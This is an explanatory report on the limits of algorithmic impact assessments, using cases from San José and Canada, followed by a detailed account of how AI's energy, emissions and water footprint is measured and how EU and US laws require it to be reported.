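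The clearest change to a system's purpose comes from San José, California. The city had mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle to test software that detects potholes and illegal dumping, as well as tents and vehicles that people are living in. Data & Society, a research institute in New York, was assessing the project with the city's digital privacy office and local community organisations. Residents feared that the city would use the software to punish homeless people instead of helping them find housing.

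In 2024, while the assessment was still under way, *The Guardian* ran a front-page story on the project that raised many of the same concerns. After a public outcry, the city stopped trying to detect tents and lived-in vehicles and turned to road safety. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, write that the article did more than the assessment to make the city respond. They conclude that organisations often react more to political backlash and legal liability than to documented community concerns.

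Young and Kneese were writing for the institute that ran the assessment, so they had no obvious reason to play down its influence. They describe press coverage and public anger but no lawsuit, so the case supports the point about politics better than the point about liability. The assessment may still have affected the new plan, since residents had named road safety as a priority during the sessions. Nobody can know whether the city would have acted on the finished assessment without the newspaper's coverage. City staff later said that public sessions or earlier publication could have addressed some of the concerns in the article.

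The San José pilot is one of several at the institute. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* also lists community testing of a chatbot for survivors of gender-based violence and a community-led assessment of data centres. These projects involve affected people, who had no direct part in the streaming company's process. But the San José case suggests that involving them does not by itself give their concerns any influence.

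Outside reviewers can also recommend changes that an organisation has good reason to reject. Canada's National Research Council reviewed the visa system and recommended experiments with more complex models. The immigration department kept its decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple tests, because they were easier to explain. The published review shows what the department chose and why.

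### Deployments stopped

None of these studies describes an assessment that stopped a deployment. San José narrowed its project after press coverage, and the Open Loop companies were only simulating compliance. Amsterdam comes closer, since it abandoned a welfare system that had three impact assessments, but the pilot's disappointing results better explain that decision.

Canadian departments publish the pre-launch version of an assessment, so the public may never see an early assessment that led officials to drop a plan. Researchers who study only published assessments will therefore miss some of the cases in which assessment had its greatest effect. To find these cases, they would need a list of every project that started an assessment, including those that never launched.

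### How many Canadian systems have been assessed?

Canada has required assessments since April 2019, but departments were slow to publish them. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* reports only 18. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, counted 22 in August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department.

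The government released its first federal register of AI systems in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries from 42 departments and agencies. They found that about 160 systems (39%) were in production and 44% were still in development.

The ratio of 22 assessments to 160 systems, about 14%, is not a compliance rate, because the counts are 15 months apart and many of the registered systems do not need an assessment. For example, the directive does not usually cover staff chatbots or legal research tools. The register study also found that 86% of the systems are for internal use. Internal use does not exempt all of them, because a tool that only officers see can still influence whether someone gets a visa or a benefit.

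The true share is unknown because the register fields that Das and colleagues list do not include whether the directive applies to a system. The law professor Teresa Scassa notes that only some of the required assessments are on the government's open data portal. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, she suggests that the register link to those that exist. If it also marked which systems need one, anyone could count the missing assessments.

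### Who decides what counts as a harm?

Critics argue that self-assessment is weak even when an organisation completes every form. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) examines how assessors construct the "impacts" that stand in for harms. Kozlowska (2021), a sociologist at Microsoft, summarises the paper in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* and gives face recognition as an example. A system could keep differences in accuracy between groups within a 10% limit and still repeatedly fail to recognise some people, who may suffer distress or lose money as a result.

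No objective standard shows when a list of impacts is complete, so the experts doing the assessment decide. Experts who depend on the developer for pay or access to the system have a reason to choose harms that the developer can measure and fix cheaply. For example, a bank's assessor might examine error rates in a credit model but not ask whether the bank should use people's shopping habits at all. Kozlowska adds a second criticism from the paper, that no forum can make an organisation act on an assessment. Canada's Treasury Board is a partial exception because it has power over Level IV systems.

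The Open Loop results fit the first criticism, because most companies wrote about technical faults that their engineers could fix. But the companies said they would revise their assessments once they had better guidance, so inexperience may explain part of the result. Trained employees at the streaming company did identify harms close to the core of the business, such as recommendations that concentrate income among popular musicians, so insiders can recognise awkward harms. The evidence supports the second criticism more strongly, since teams at the same company struggled to get time and staff for problems they had already described.

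Independent assessors are still partly dependent in this way. Young and Kneese recommend working with journalists and advocacy groups to put pressure on decision-makers, but acknowledge that assessors often need a close partnership with the developer or deployer to see a system before launch. A developer that expects bad publicity may refuse them access.

Supporters of assessments reply that much of the benefit is gradual. Ashar and colleagues, citing the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, say assessments are meant to make developers think methodically about their systems and document their decisions. Young and Kneese argue that a slower schedule can be useful because it gives city workers time to hear from residents and reconsider their priorities. These effects are plausible but hard to measure. Benoit Deshaies, an official who helps run Canada's process, told Kaye that assessments had improved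 over five years. He and a colleague said that assessments were better when departments involved lawyers and subject specialists as well as technical staff. But better assessments do not necessarily lead to better systems, and Deshaies was judging a programme he oversees.

The evidence that outsiders use the records is firmer. The Canadian immigration lawyer William Tao and his colleagues had little success requesting the department's analyses of how its systems affect different groups. The department then published one alongside its assessment of a tool for youth work permits. This helped the lawyers discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the department categorises applicants. A lawyer who knows this can ask better questions about a client's case.

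This benefit depends on publication. In the visa assessment that Das and colleagues studied, the department described processes for testing bias and logging when officers override the system, but repeatedly said that the supporting material was not public.

### Lessons from environmental assessment

Environmental impact assessment has a much longer record, which shows the limits of a duty to study harm. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a planned ski resort, the US Supreme Court held that the National Environmental Policy Act requires a process and does not dictate the result. An agency that has properly identified and considered the damage may still approve the project. Likewise, under any AI law that requires only an assessment, the welfare office could record that claimants will miss their rent and still use the system.

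*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on California's environmental law to propose a stronger duty for AI, and calls for a "substantive, rather than procedural" commitment to accountability and against discrimination. California's agencies must generally adopt feasible measures that would substantially reduce a project's serious environmental harms, but they can approve the project despite the harm that remains. Under a similar rule for AI, the welfare office would have to keep paying claimants during investigations if it reasonably could. The proposal would also require organisations to compare several designs and explain their choice.

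Environmental assessment also shows why these effects are hard to measure. An agency that expects objections may move a planned road away from a wetland before it publishes anything. A researcher who compares the published statement with the finished road will find no change, even though the assessment changed the route. AI teams can also drop a risky feature before anyone outside sees it. Canada could reveal such changes by publishing both the early and pre-launch versions of each assessment, though researchers would still have to find out why a design changed.

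Other lessons carry over less well. People who live near a planned dam can usually see that it will affect them, so they know when to use their rights to comment and sue, but a benefit claimant may never learn that a model ranked their claim, and most AI assessment rules include no comparable rights. For a dam, the study before construction matters most because little can be undone once the valley is flooded. A welfare office can switch off a ranking model or change its threshold within days, so repeating the assessment with real outcomes can still prevent much of the harm.

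## How is the environmental footprint of an AI system measured?

Analysts usually measure an AI system's footprint through life cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials through manufacture and use to disposal. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a guide for companies from the software firm Watershed, reports that published estimates for a single query can differ by several orders of magnitude. The estimates depend on what analysts count, which model they study and what they assume about the electricity it uses.

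### The unit and the boundary

An analyst first chooses a functional unit, the amount of service that the result refers to. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the ISO standards for life cycle assessment to AI models. They suggest a set of trained models as the unit for a developer and a batch of answered queries for a user. Two results are comparable only if the units match. For example, Fernandez and colleagues say the per-prompt figures from OpenAI and Google are hard to compare because it is unclear what kinds of prompts each figure covers.

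The analyst then chooses which stages to include. A full assessment covers making the hardware, training the model, running it and disposing of the hardware. For the chosen stages, the analyst lists what goes in and comes out, such as electricity, water, metals and waste, and uses the list to calculate effects such as global warming or the depletion of scarce metals. Finally, the analyst checks which stage contributes most and how much weak data could change the result.

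*Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025) describes a carbon footprint as a shortened environmental assessment that covers only effects on the climate. It needs less data than a full assessment, but it can mislead. For example, a data centre that saves electricity by evaporating more water will have a smaller carbon footprint, even in a region short of water.

Even a single stage can be hard to define, because developers try out many designs before the final training run. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that final runs took less than a quarter of the research computing at OpenAI and two other developers, so an assessment of the final run alone would leave out most of that computing. The balance between experiments and training varies between companies and over time. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (Rottenberg,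 Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) cites a 2022 article from Facebook in which experiments used 10% of the power, training 20% and inference 70%.

### The formulas

Three formulas cover most of the calculation:

- Energy = average power of the equipment × running time × data-centre overhead
- Emissions = energy × carbon intensity of the electricity + a share of the emissions from making the hardware
- Water = equipment energy × cooling water per kilowatt-hour + total energy × water that power stations consume per kilowatt-hour

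The overhead factor, called power usage effectiveness (PUE), is the data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity use of its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.25 means cooling and power conversion add a quarter to the equipment's consumption. Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour. Analysts express it in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO₂e), which converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

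The power an AI system uses is hard to measure. Software can read the sensors in a chip, but Kim and colleagues note that these readings may miss part of the load. A meter on the building records all the electricity used there but cannot show which model used it.

The emissions from making the hardware also have to be divided among the jobs that run on it. Fernandez and colleagues divide them by time, so a job that occupies a server for 1% of the server's working life is assigned 1% of the emissions from making it. They say that researchers have not yet settled which method works best. To include training, they divide the emissions from training and the experiments by the number of requests the model will answer in its lifetime. A developer that publishes a footprint at launch has to guess that number.

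### A worked example

Suppose the vendor of the invented welfare office's ranking system adds a large language model to process every letter claimants attach. The functional unit is one claim, and the office handles 50,000 a year. The model runs on a rented server that draws 4 kilowatts (kW) while working. The accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the calculation, use 3 kW, and the rest of the server uses 1 kW. The server processes 500 claims an hour, so a year's claims take 100 hours.

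The server therefore uses 400 kilowatt-hours (kWh). With a PUE of 1.25, the data centre uses 500 kWh, or 10 watt-hours (Wh) per claim, enough to run a 10-watt light bulb for an hour. On a grid that emits 400 g of CO₂e per kWh, each claim causes 4 g of emissions.

Making and scrapping the server causes 4,000 kg of emissions, spread over its life of five years, or about 44,000 hours. The office's 100 hours account for 9 kg of that, or 0.2 g per claim. Training the model caused 1,000 tonnes of emissions, and the developer expects a billion requests, so training adds 1 g per claim. The total is 5.2 g per claim, or 260 kg a year.

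For water, suppose that cooling consumes 1 litre per kWh of server electricity, or 8 millilitres (mL) per claim. Power stations consume about 4.5 litres per kWh, roughly the 2023 average for electricity used by US data centres, which adds 45 mL per claim. An analyst who counted only on-site water would report 8 mL instead of 53 mL.

The next table shows what happens to the energy and emissions when the boundary or the grid changes.

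| What the analyst counts | Grid (g CO₂e per kWh) | Energy per claim | Emissions per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators only | 400 | 6 Wh | 2.4 g |
| Whole server and data-centre overhead | 400 | 10 Wh | 4.0 g |
| The same, plus hardware and training | 400 | 10 Wh | 5.2 g |
| The same, on a clean grid | 50 | 10 Wh | 1.7 g |
| The same, on a coal-heavy grid | 800 | 10 Wh | 9.2 g |
| The same, with a server reserved for the office | 400 | 118 Wh | 64 g |

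On the clean grid, hardware and training cause 1.2 of the 1.7 g, so counting only the electricity used to read letters would miss most of the footprint. The last row assumes that confidentiality rules stop the office from sharing the server. The machine would then draw 0.5 kW while idle for the other 8,660 hours of the year, and the office would have to count all the manufacturing emissions for that year. Emissions per claim would be 12 times as high for reading the same letters.

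The grid makes a similar difference for real models. Rottenberg and colleagues list 433 megawatt-hours for training BLOOM, an open language model, on a grid at 57 g per kWh, which comes to 25 tonnes of emissions before overhead. The same electricity would have caused 186 tonnes on the grid used for OpenAI's GPT-3, which the table lists at 429 g per kWh.

### Google's study of a single prompt

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (August 2025), Elsworth, Huang and colleagues at Google describe how they measured the footprint of the Gemini assistant. They identified every model behind the assistant, including the small ones that sort and route prompts, and traced the machines that ran them. They then measured the electricity at the machines' power supplies, added overhead and divided by the number of prompts.

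The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh. The accelerators used 0.14 Wh of that, processors and memory 0.06, idle machines kept ready for surges 0.02, and cooling and other overhead 0.02. To match the way outside benchmarks usually work, the researchers also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh, which counts only the accelerators in the most efficient tenth of data centres. Even the 0.24 Wh figure excludes training, networks outside the data centre and users' devices.

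Google estimates that a Gemini prompt emits 0.03 g of CO₂e and uses 0.26 mL of water, or about five drops. The water figure covers only cooling at data centres. Mukherjee (2026) reports in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* that researchers have objected that the real figure is far higher when it includes the water power plants use. At the US average of 4.5 litres per kWh, power generation would add 1.1 mL and make the total about five times as large. That is still only a quarter of a teaspoon per prompt, so the omission matters mainly for comparisons and for the total over billions of prompts.

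OpenAI has published much less. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a June 2025 blog post that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues point out that Altman did not explain what the figure includes, so nobody can properly compare it with their own.

### Mistral's life cycle assessment

The French developer Mistral drew a wider boundary. The consultancy Carbone 4 assessed its model Mistral Large 2 with support from France's ecological transition agency, and two other consultancies reviewed the work. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives two sets of results:

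| Effect | Training and 18 months of use | One 400-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | 20,400 tonnes CO₂e | 1.14 g CO₂e |
| Water | 281,000 cubic metres | 45 mL |
| Depletion of materials | 660 kg antimony equivalent | 0.16 mg antimony equivalent |

A token is a word or part of a word, and 400 tokens fill about a page. Antimony equivalent is a unit for comparing the use of scarce materials. Extracting a kilogram of gold counts as 2.35 kg of antimony equivalent, so the 660 kg corresponds to about 280 kg of gold.

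Mistral's emissions figure for one answer is 38 times Google's figure for Gemini, and its water figure is about 170 times Google's, but the two companies measured different things. Mistral used the average emissions of local grids, while Google lowered its figure to account for the clean power it buys. If Google had also used local grid averages, its emissions figure would be about 0.09 g, and the gap would shrink from 38-fold to 12-fold. Mistral also included more of the supply chain, and it assessed one large model, whereas Google's median covers a mix of models and prompts of no stated length. Some of the remaining gap may well reflect Google's efficient chips and busy servers, but these two studies can't show how much.

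Mistral calls its study a first approximation. There is no reliable inventory of what it takes to make a graphics processing unit (GPU), the most common kind of accelerator, so the consultants had to estimate a significant part of the total. In *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI*, Carbone 4 asks chip makers such as Nvidia to publish better data.

### Reasoning models and agents

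Both company studies cover ordinary chatbot answers from 2025. Many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and agents call a model at each of the many steps in a task. These uses take far more energy than ordinary answers, and most of the evidence about them comes from outside the companies.

Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025) introduced a benchmark that runs open models (ones anyone can download) on the same type of chip and measures the GPU's energy use. Fortune (2025) reports that the benchmark's researchers tested 40 models in December 2025 and found that models with reasoning switched on used 30 times more energy on average than models that lacked it or had it switched off. Model size explains only part of the variation. In one class on the AI Energy Score leaderboard, a model with 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training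 adjusts) was five times the size of one with 0.6 billion but used 23 times the energy per query, 12.8 Wh compared with 0.55 Wh.

The benchmark also gives models star ratings. According to Hugging Face, these compare a model only with others that do the same task and, for text models, belong to the same size class. A large model with five stars may therefore use more energy than a small one with two. The tests run one query at a time, while a commercial service processes many together, which spreads the energy use across them. Elsworth and colleagues show that such choices can change the result severalfold, with two methods giving about 1.7 Wh and 0.3 Wh per prompt for the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

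ML.ENERGY, a benchmark from the University of Michigan, tries to reproduce the conditions of a real service. It also finds large differences in energy use between open models, up to 300-fold for some tasks (Michigan Engineering, 2026). A customer's choice of model can therefore affect energy use more than any improvement in the data centre's cooling.

Outsiders cannot directly measure the energy use of closed models, which run only on their developers' servers. As of September 2026, no AI company had published how its own models compare in energy use, according to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026). The Sustainable AI Group, a research company, now estimates closed models' energy use by measuring open models on known hardware, matching each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it, and inferring its energy use from theirs. It estimated that large models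 such as Anthropic's Opus used nearly four times as much energy as small ones such as Haiku. The group's chief executive, who also co-leads AI Energy Score, has invited the developers to correct the estimates with real data.

Emissions estimates depend heavily on default settings. The Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* assumes electricity from on-site gas turbines at 640 g per kWh and a PUE of 1.45, which gives 928 g of emissions for each kWh a server uses. Google's own figures, 94 g and a PUE of 1.09, give 102 g. The dashboard lets users change both settings, but a reader who compared the two sources using the defaults would see a ninefold difference that has nothing to do with the models.

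The most detailed account of agents' energy use comes from one person, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather. *The real energy use of agentic AI*, posted on Skeptical Science in August 2026, analyses eight weeks of his work with the coding agent Claude Code. His 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens, about 96% of them from the agent rereading its own earlier work. Hausfather estimates that this used 170 kWh in total, or 150 Wh per prompt, about 600 times the energy of the median chatbot prompt. The token count is exact, but the energy per token is an outside estimate, and the plausible range is 60 to 290 Wh per prompt. Hausfather describes his use as heavier than most people's, so the result is a poor guide to the average user's consumption.

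"One prompt" is a poor functional unit for agents. According to Trellis, Watershed proposes reporting kilograms of CO₂e per million tokens, along with electricity use. Tokens are easy to count, and many companies already track them. But an agent uses much less energy to reread a token than to write one, and a careful model may use more tokens on its first attempt but avoid a second. Energy per finished task would be more useful to a buyer, though someone would have to define when a task is finished.

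### Typical prompts and total use

Google reports a median because a few very long prompts would pull up an average and make it unrepresentative of typical use. It ranks the models behind Gemini by energy per prompt, finds the model that serves the median prompt, and reports that model's average energy per prompt. This figure is a fair estimate for one ordinary prompt, but it can't be used to calculate the footprint of the whole service.

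Suppose 90 of every 100 prompts take 0.24 Wh and the other ten take 10 Wh. The median is 0.24 Wh, but the mean is 1.2 Wh, and the ten heavy prompts use more than 80% of the energy. If those ten took 100 Wh each, the median would not change. Elsworth and colleagues had the total energy and the number of prompts for their calculation. If Google published both, anyone could work out the mean and track total energy use from year to year.

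The same gap explains why reassuring and alarming figures about AI can both be right. Ostrovsky estimates that a short message to a free chatbot, including a share of the model's development, uses 0.6 Wh, less than a microwave uses in 10 seconds. Ostrovsky also reports that AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York State's peak demand.

### Purchased clean power or the local grid

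A company can count the emissions from its electricity in two ways. Location-based accounting uses the average emissions of the grid that supplies the data centre. Market-based accounting gives the company credit for the clean power it has bought, even if the power enters the grid somewhere else or at another time of day. For 2024, Google's location-based figure was 345 g per kWh. Its clean power purchases reduced this by 251 g, to the 94 g it used in the prompt study.

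Google argues that its purchases work, since its market-based electricity emissions fell between 2023 and 2024 while its consumption grew. Critics reply that a data centre still draws power from gas plants on a windless night, whatever contracts its owner holds. Carbone 4 says current accounting rules for "green" electricity do little to speed the move away from fossil fuels, and Mistral recommends the location-based method for future studies.

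Much depends on whether the purchase led to more clean power. A long-term contract that lets a developer finance a new wind farm probably does, while a certificate from a dam that has run for decades probably doesn't, because the dam would have produced the same electricity anyway. Both can count equally in market-based totals. Readers can judge for themselves if a company publishes both its market-based and location-based figures and says what it bought. The location-based figure is better for comparing models because it does not depend on how much the owner spends on contracts.

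### Dividing a shared data centre

Most data centres also run other work, such as email, video and web search, so analysts have to decide how much of a centre's footprint to attribute to AI. Rottenberg and colleagues, drawing on the International Energy Agency, explain that estimates of AI's share of data-centre electricity vary widely because AI and other tasks are increasingly hard to tell apart, few operators publish data by type of work, and studies define AI differently. For example, an AI-written summary at the top of search results could be counted as either AI or web search.

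AI's share of a data centre's energy use also depends on how analysts allocate the energy used by shared equipment. In a hypothetical data centre that uses 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, AI servers use 50, other servers use 30, and cooling and backup use 20. AI's share is 50 GWh if analysts count only the AI servers, and 62.5 GWh if they divide the shared 20 in proportion to server use. If the operator installed all the extra cooling for AI, one could argue for 70 GWh. None of these figures is wrong, but an operator could choose whichever looks best, so it should publish the allocation rule with the figure.

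Emissions can also move from one category of a company's accounts to another. Under the usual accounting standard, scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, scope 2 those from producing the energy it buys, and scope 3 those elsewhere in its supply chain. A bank that runs a model in its own data centre reports the electricity under scope 2. If it moves the same model to a rented cloud server, the emissions move to scope 3, as Kim and colleagues explain. A reader who looked only at scopes 1 and 2 would wrongly conclude that the bank had cut its emissions.

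### Rebound effects

When a technology becomes more efficient, people may use it more, which can cancel some or all of the saving. Economists call this a rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when total consumption rises. If a new model used a quarter of the energy per document, but the welfare office had it read five times as many documents, total energy use would rise by 25%.

Google reports that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mostly because of better models. But Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) note in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that the company's total emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019. Hausfather likewise notes that AI chips do roughly 150 times as much calculation per unit of energy as in 2016, yet AI's total energy consumption has kept growing.

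These figures show that efficiency has not been enough to stop growth, but they do not measure the rebound. ChatGPT went from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky, and many of those people would have started using it even if each answer had used more energy. To measure the rebound, researchers would have to estimate how much people would have used AI without the efficiency gains. Koomey (2026) says in *A short framing article about energy use and AI, just released* that current large-scale economic models do not represent technological change in enough detail to test such interactions. A footprint per prompt leaves out the rebound, which is another reason to publish totals.

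### Emissions that AI may avoid

Technology companies often argue that AI will cut more emissions in other industries than it causes, for example by running heating systems or power grids more efficiently. Avoided emissions can't be measured directly, so an analyst has to compare actual emissions with an estimate of what they would have been without the AI, and the result depends on that estimate. Suppose an AI controller cuts a building's emissions by 100 tonnes compared with the year before. If an ordinary programmable thermostat would have saved 80 tonnes, the additional saving from the AI is only 20 tonnes.

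Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026) reviewed the most prominent claims of this kind. It found that most concerned traditional AI, such as forecasting and control software, which uses much less energy than chatbots and image generators, and that the claims tended to rest on weak evidence. The group campaigns against fossil fuels and has an interest in this conclusion. Ostrovsky, whose overview is much less critical of AI, agrees that many of the potential savings would come from traditional machine learning, but adds that language models might also help by speeding up scientific research. Savings from a grid-forecasting tool should not be subtracted from a chatbot's footprint.

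A fair balance would also include the emissions that AI adds elsewhere, for instance by making oil and gas cheaper to extract. Carbone 4 suggests that technology companies publish a "green share" of their customers, so that outsiders can see which industries their products help. Until someone can estimate added and avoided emissions with equal care, it is safer to report avoided emissions separately than to subtract them from the measured footprint.

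## Who must report AI's environmental footprint, and who checks the figures?

Reporting rules cover the AI model, the data centre where it runs, and the company that owns or uses the data centre. None of the main rules requires a developer to publish an independently checked footprint for a single AI product. Regulators keep most of the figures on models and data centres confidential. California requires an outside check of large companies' emissions, but it waived the check for the first reports, which were due in November 2026.

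The table compares the main duties that lawmakers have passed.

| Rule | What it covers | What the organisation reports | Who receives it | What the public sees | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI models | Energy use, known or estimated | EU AI Office, on request | Nothing | None as a matter of routine |
| EU data-centre scheme | Sites with at least 500 kW of computing equipment | Energy, water and efficiency, yearly | National authorities and an EU database | National and EU totals | None as a matter of routine |
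| New Jersey's 2026 law | Data centres | Energy, water and backup power, twice a year | State utilities board | A summary | None |
| California's AB 1577 | Sites of 10 megawatts (MW) or more | Energy and fuel, yearly, with monthly figures | State Energy Commission | Anonymous, combined figures | None |
| California's SB 253 | Companies with over $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state | Scope 1 and 2 emissions, yearly | State air regulator | Each company's report | Limited assurance, waived for 2026 |

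### Models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation for regulators. It must include the model's known or estimated energy consumption, as Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026) note in *VERA*. Developers give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, only on request rather than every year, and the public has no right to see it. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025. Older models have until August 2027, and developers of most open models are exempt.

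The documentation must cover energy use but not water use or the emissions from making chips. The Act also leaves unclear which computing to count, so one developer might count only the final training run while another includes its experiments. A developer that never measured its energy use may estimate it from the amount of computing. Two developers could therefore give regulators very different figures for similar models. The Act calls for standards on reporting energy use over the life cycle, which could make the figures easier to compare.

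Customers who run an open model on their own machines can measure part of its footprint themselves. VERA, a tool that the bank BNP Paribas uses to review language models, records how much energy each test run consumes. It cannot show how much energy the developer used for training.

### Data centres

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data-centre operators to report each year on their electricity and water use, their share of renewable energy and their reuse of waste heat. The public database shows only national and EU totals, so people who live near a data centre can't use it to look up that site's water use. *Data Center Legislation Targets Footprint* (Jones, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the EU proposed a common rating scheme for data centres and opened a consultation on minimum standards, which runs until 14 December. A separate EU proposal sets a target of 1.15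 for average power usage effectiveness (PUE). That would limit the electricity used for cooling and other overhead, but a very large site could meet the target and still strain the local grid.

A law signed by New Jersey's governor on 27 August 2026 requires data center operators to report their total energy use, the energy used for cooling and for computing equipment, their water sources and their peak daily water use (Nieto-Munoz, 2026, *New NJ law requires data centers to report water and energy use*). The daily peak matters because water suppliers have to build enough capacity for the hottest day, and a yearly total can hide that demand. The public will get a summary, but the law limits what people can obtain through records requests. Ben Dziobek, who runs a climate campaign group, objected that companies can report without independent verification. The state could check most electricity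 figures cheaply against utilities' meter readings, but water from private wells and power from on-site generators would be harder to check.

California went further in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven laws on data centres: Assembly Bills 1577, 2383, 2469 and 2619 and Senate Bills 886, 887 and 1168 (Xinhua, *California enacts 7 laws tightening data center rules*, 2026). The year before, he had vetoed a water-reporting bill, saying he was reluctant to add requirements "without understanding the full impact on businesses" (CalMatters, 2025). LAist's *Newsom clamps down on California data centers* (2026) reports that public opinion had turned against the industry by the time he signed the new laws.

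AB 1577, as given in GovBuddy's *AB 1577* (2026), requires data centre operators to send the state Energy Commission their peak load, total electricity use, power usage effectiveness (PUE), on-site generation and fuel use. A company that applies to build a data centre must also give the local authority estimates of its yearly energy use, on-site generation and noise. The commission will publish only anonymous, combined data, and neither it nor the local authority may reveal a specific customer's energy use. At a site with a single tenant, the customer's energy use is almost the same as the site's total, so the ban on revealing customer data may keep both secret.

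AB 1577 does not cover water, but other laws in the package require developers of proposed data centres to tell local governments and water suppliers how much water they expect to use, and to pay for the upgrades needed to supply it. SB 886 and SB 1168 concern electricity rates, and KTVU's *California lawmakers pass slew of data center bills* describes their purpose as protecting ordinary customers from the data centres' costs.

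The United States has no federal reporting duty specific to AI data centres. A bill introduced in June 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, would require yearly reports from AI data centres above 50 MW. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would publish them, except for confidential commercial information. The EPA could fine an operator whose report was six months late, but the bill does not set the amount. The 50 MW threshold is five times California's and about 100 times the EU's. The bill counts connected facilities together, so an operator could not avoid reporting by splitting a site into smaller buildings. A 2024 version would have made reporting voluntary.

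None of the site rules lawmakers have passed require operators to report AI separately from other computing. A regulator could learn that a building's electricity use had doubled in a year, but not whether a chatbot or a video service caused the increase.

### Environmental review before construction

Reporting starts once a site is running or its owner applies for a permit. A project's environmental review comes before approval, while the authorities can still demand changes. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act requires a review only when a federal agency has a decision to make, such as on a wetlands permit or the use of federal land. A company that builds on its own land with local permits may not need one.

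Recent changes have narrowed federal review further. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to find exemptions for large data-centre projects, and to presume that federal funding of less than half a project's cost does not trigger the Act. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects. An agency reviewing a gas pipeline can therefore probably leave out the effects of the data centre that will burn the gas.

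California's own review law applies to state and local decisions, so it reaches many more data centres. SB 887 bars data centres from using categorical exemptions, which let whole classes of projects skip review because the state considers them harmless. After an initial review, the authority can still decide that a project will have no significant effect and so needs no full environmental impact report. In *SB 887 Would Curb CEQA Exemptions for Data Centers*, the law firm Manatt doubts that the change will have much practical effect, because large data centres probably seldom qualified for the exemptions.

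The same law offers faster court proceedings to projects that meet strict conditions. To qualify, according to GovBuddy's *SB 887* (2026), the developer must pay for the grid upgrades, install enough storage to run the site for four hours at peak demand, and avoid raising the state's fossil fuel use. Within five years of opening, carbon-free sources must meet the site's demand in every hour, which is much harder than matching a year's consumption with clean power bought at other times of day.

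### xAI's gas turbines in Memphis

A data centre built by xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, shows how a large source of pollution can start up before anyone reviews it. In 2024 the company converted a former appliance factory in south-west Memphis, Tennessee, within a few months. The grid could not supply enough power that quickly, so xAI brought in portable gas turbines. The site is near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that already had heavy industry close by.

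Gas turbines on this scale normally need an air permit, but the Shelby County Health Department, the local air regulator, held that portable turbines could run without one for up to 364 days. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. That spring the Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit law firm, photographed the site from the air and counted 35. The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were running, but the law firm's thermal images showed heat coming from 33.

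In July 2025 the health department approved 15 turbines until January 2027, limiting their emissions and requiring pollution-control equipment. But residents had already been breathing the exhaust for months, and the permit review did not assess the 20 turbines missing from the application. The city tested the air in June 2025 and found no dangerous levels of the pollutants it measured. It did not measure ozone, a main component of smog that forms when nitrogen oxides from sources such as turbines react in sunlight.

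xAI then set up more turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators again treated them as temporary equipment that needed no permit. In January 2026 the EPA rejected that reading of the law in a new rule on gas turbines.

A reporting duty could have helped in Memphis if someone had checked the reports against what was on the site. California's AB 1577 would make the operator of a data centre like the one in Memphis estimate its on-site generation when applying for a permit, then report its actual generation and fuel use every year. But it does not require anyone to count the turbines, and the Energy Commission would not publish the site's figures.

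### Companies

SB 253 covers about 2,500 companies, including the large AI developers, according to Marketplace's *California wants receipts on AI's impact on climate change* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had never published a carbon report before. Covered companies had to report their scope 1 and 2 emissions by 10 November 2026, under a regulation that took effect only on 12 October, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026).

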